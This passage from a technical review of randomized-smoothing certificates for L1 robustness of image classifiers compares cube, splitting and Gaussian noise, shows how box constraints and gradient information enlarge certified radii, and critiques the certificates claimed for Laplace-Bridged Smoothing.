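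Part of the lead comes from how the noisy image represents missing information. With cube noise at λ = 1.5, a noisy value between −0.5 and 1.5 is equally likely whatever the original pixel value was, so it carries no information about that pixel. This happens with probability (2λ − 1)/(2λ), which is two thirds here and 92% at σ = 3.5. Splitting noise leaves the same share of pixels without information but sets all of them to 1/2, so the network has to learn to ignore one value instead of a wide interval.

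For a single pixel, a simple function converts cube noise into splitting noise by mapping the whole uninformative interval to 1/2 and rescaling the values on either side. Levine and Feizi tested whether putting a trained denoising network in front of the classifier would close the gap between the two kinds of noise. The gap remained, even though one might expect a network to learn this function. This fits the earlier experiments with cube noise, in which the form of the noise affected how well convolutional networks learned.

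The rest of the lead comes from exactness. To separate the two effects, Levine and Feizi also tested splitting noise with independent cuts, certified by ordinary sampling. Their comparison on CIFAR-10 changes with the noise level:

- At σ = 0.15, the three methods hardly differ, and with stability training cube noise is slightly ahead of exact splitting noise.
- At intermediate levels, sampled splitting noise performs about as well as cube noise, while the exact version is better than both. Exactness accounts for most of the gain.
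- At high levels, the largest gap is between cube noise and sampled splitting noise, so most of the gain comes from the representation.

The separation is not perfect, because the exact version also uses dependent cuts, and its networks trained on them.

An exact count helps mainly because it also gives the runner-up's share, which allows the larger radius based on the gap between the top two classes. With shares of 45% and 25% at σ = 1, the exact version certifies a radius of 0.35 where the usual procedure abstains. Removing random sampling error helps little, because that error is already tiny with 100,000 copies. A sampled certificate for cube noise could therefore gain some of the same improvement by placing a separate confidence bound on each class.

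### Attacked images have to stay in range

*Improving L1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, by Voráček and Hein (2023), drops the assumption that the attacker may use the whole L1 ball. Every valid image lies in the box [0, 1]^d, and a system can easily detect an input outside it.

The geometry of the cube shows how this limit enlarges the certified radius. If an attacker changes the pixel values by v₁, …, v_d, the original and shifted cubes overlap in a share of their volume equal to the product of the factors 1 − |vᵢ|/(2λ). For a given L1 size, the overlap is smallest when the attacker concentrates the change on as few values as possible. In the box, no value can change by more than 1. A change of size 4 must therefore involve at least four values, which leaves an overlap of at least (1 − 1/(2λ))⁴. The certificate holds as long as the overlap exceeds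 3/2 − ρ, so for radii above 1 cube noise certifies at least

R = log(3/2 − ρ)/log(1 − 1/(2λ)).

At σ = 3.5 and ρ = 0.83, the usual formula gives a radius of 4.0 and this one gives 4.65. The maximum radius, reached at ρ = 1, rises from 6.1 to 8.0.

Accounting for each pixel's starting value helps further, because a mid-grey pixel can change by only 1/2. But the overlap never exceeds exp(−‖v‖₁/(2λ)), even if the attacker spreads the change evenly. For cube noise, the limit on pixel values can therefore raise the radius by at most 21% at ρ = 0.83 and 39% at ρ = 1. If the image contains a fully black or fully white value, the limit does not increase radii up to 1, since the attacker can change that value by 1.

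Gaussian noise gains much more from the limit that no value changes by more than 1. Under this limit, the square of a change's L2 length is at most its L1 size. A Gaussian certificate with an L2 radius R of at least 1 therefore covers all valid changes up to an L1 size of R², compared with R without the limit.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' Gaussian networks certified 19% of images at an L2 radius of 2 and 12% at a radius of 3. Certifying an L1 radius of 4 ordinarily requires certifying an L2 radius of 4. Certified accuracy there must be 12% or less if it keeps falling with the radius. When pixel values are limited to the box, an L2 radius of 2 is enough, so the same networks certify 19%. Yang and colleagues certified 25% at this L1 radius with cube noise, without using the box limit.

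The next table gives the ρ needed to certify an L1 radius of 4.

| Noise level σ | Cube | Cube, values in range | Gaussian | Gaussian, values in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | impossible | impossible | 0.996 | 0.909 |
| 2.5 | 0.962 | 0.888 | 0.945 | 0.788 |
| 3.5 | 0.830 | 0.791 | 0.873 | 0.716 |

At σ = 3.5, adding the limit switches the noise with the weaker requirement from cube to Gaussian. The Wulff crystal theorem explains this switch, because the limit changes the set of attacks. For a radius of 4, ignoring each pixel's starting value, this set is a polytope whose vertices have four entries of 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. Swapping coordinates and flipping signs can map any vertex to any other, so the theorem also applies to this polytope, but the resulting crystal is not a cube.

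The growth rates at p = 1/2 show that Gaussian noise becomes better than cube noise as more pixel values shift. When one value shifts by 1, the rate is 0.29/σ under cube noise and 0.40/σ under Gaussian noise. For two values, the rates are nearly equal, at 0.58/σ and 0.56/σ. For four, they are 1.15/σ and 0.80/σ. Cube noise is therefore better for certifying small L1 radii, but at large radii its advantage depends on attacks that cannot produce a valid image. It may still certify more images in practice, because convolutional networks are more accurate under it. A fair test would train networks with each kind of noise at the same wide noise levels and certify both with the limit.

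Exact splitting noise cannot use the limit in the same way. Cube noise gains because independent noise on several pixels sometimes crosses several edges at once, and the sum of the probabilities counts those cases more than once. Exact splitting noise uses a single random number with fixed offsets, so an attacker can choose pixels whose cuts matter in different evaluations. The events then never coincide, and the union bound is exact.

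### Certificates that use more than ρ

The samples that give ρ also contain other information about the base classifier. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) uses such information to enlarge the certificate. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lists this among several attempts to narrow the gap between the robustness smoothing can certify and the robustness networks show under attack. Another attempt uses the base classifier's Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast its output can change.

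The simplest addition to ρ is the gradient of the error probability, which gives its initial rate of change in every direction. For Gaussian noise, one can estimate it without running the network again:

gradient = (average of δ over all noisy copies, with δ set to zero where the answer was right)/σ².

With 100,000 copies and ρ = 0.9, the standard error of each entry of the estimated gradient is about 0.001/σ. The gradient's length is at most 0.175/σ at this ρ, so the samples are easily enough to detect whether any single pixel has a large influence.

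Knowing the gradient helps because the usual Gaussian certificate must allow for a base classifier with a flat boundary. Such a classifier has the largest gradient possible for its ρ. If the measured gradient is zero, the worst region consistent with it is two opposite half-spaces, one on each side of x. At ρ = 0.9, each begins 1.64σ from x, compared with 1.28σ for a single half-space. The attacker can approach only one at a time, so the certified radius rises to 1.64σ, a gain of 28%. The gain is about 51% at ρ = 0.8 and 11% at ρ = 0.99.

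A gradient of the greatest possible length can help even more against L1 changes. The base classifier must then have a flat boundary, and the gradient gives its orientation. If the gradient is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changing one value has little effect, and the L1 radius is 55 times the usual one. The usual L1 radius is the best possible only if a gradient of this length lies entirely along one value. Image classifiers rarely depend so heavily on a single value, so the gradient should help more against L1 changes than against L2 changes.

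Real gradients fall between these extremes, and a certificate has to allow for the error in estimating them. The approach also suits Gaussian noise better than cube noise, because under cube noise the gradient depends on the base classifier's behavior on the cube's faces, where ordinary samples never land. Estimating it would require separate samples for each pair of opposite faces, which means 3,072 sets for a CIFAR-10 image.

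Yang and colleagues suggested two ways around their limit on certified radii, and one is to use more information than ρ alone. For L1, this could also get past the limit from Gauss's inequality. The question of which noise shape is best remains open, because a noise that is optimal when only ρ is known may be a poor choice for measuring a gradient.

### The results of Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

The highest L1 figures come from Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, the method that Lin and colleagues proposed in 2026. On CIFAR-10 they report the following certified accuracies:

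| L1 radius | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube noise, ordinary smoothing | 69.8% | 59.4% | 43.7% | 29.2% |
| Laplace noise, Laplace-Bridged | 84.3% | 82.0% | 78.4% | 76.1% |
| Cube noise, Laplace-Bridged | 86.1% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 81.0% |

The networks certified with the new method were trained without noise, while those in the first row were trained with it. The new method's certificates do not hold for the network itself. If they did, they would be a far larger advance than any change of noise shape.

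The method avoids running the network on noisy copies. It estimates ρ in four steps:

1. Run the network once on the clean image and compute how its internal features respond to small changes. Treat this response as linear.
2. Under that approximation, noise on the input produces roughly Gaussian noise on the network's class scores. Calculate the mean and covariance of the scores, with an allowance for uncertainty in the weights of the last layer.
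3. Replace the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over lists of probabilities. This replacement is the "Laplace bridge".
4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and compute a lower confidence bound. Convert the bound into a radius with the usual formula.

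The confidence bound in the last step covers only the error of sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, not the errors from treating the network as linear or from replacing the distribution. Lin and colleagues prove a theorem that bounds the difference between the original distribution and its replacement when the covariance of the scores is small, but the certificate does not subtract this difference from ρ. The theorem does not bound the error of the linear approximation.

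The linear approximation assumes small noise, but certification uses large noise. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 length of about 28. To certify an L1 radius of 3, cube noise needs a σ of at least 1.73, so its length is at least about 96. The image itself, with values between 0 and 1, has a length of at most about 55. A deep network's response to tiny changes gives little information about its behaviour under noise this large.

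The paper's own L2 results show how large the error is. Lin and colleagues applied ordinary sampling to networks trained without noise, using Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5:

| | CIFAR-10, radius 0 | CIFAR-10, radius 1 | ImageNet, radius 0 | ImageNet, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Laplace-Bridged | 85.4% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 46.5% |

At radius 0, a certificate only requires the correct class to win more than half of the noisy copies (ρ > 1/2). Ordinary sampling shows this for 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images, while the Laplace-Bridged bound puts ρ above one half for 85.4%. So for about 77% of the images, the supposed lower bound on ρ is above one half although the 100,000 noisy copies do not support it. The usual theorem computes the radius from ρ, so the radius is not guaranteed if ρ is wrong.

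Training with noise provides another check. It greatly raises the true ρ, so a valid method should certify more images afterwards, but the Laplace-Bridged results became modestly worse. Lin and colleagues explain that noise training moves the class scores out of the range where their approximation is most accurate.

The L1 figures have even less support, because the theory covers only Gaussian noise. The estimate of ρ uses only the noise's covariance, so it is the same for cube, Laplace and Gaussian noise with the same σ. This contradicts the experiments in which networks reached different accuracies under these noises.

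At best, the reported percentages describe a linear approximation of the network around each image. They are not comparable with the certified accuracies for cube or splitting noise, which come from evaluating the real network. The method takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, against 9.8 seconds for ordinary sampling, because it skips the measurements on which the guarantee depends. Attacking certified images within the claimed radius would test the certificates directly, since one success would refute the certificate for that image. Lin and colleagues report no such test.
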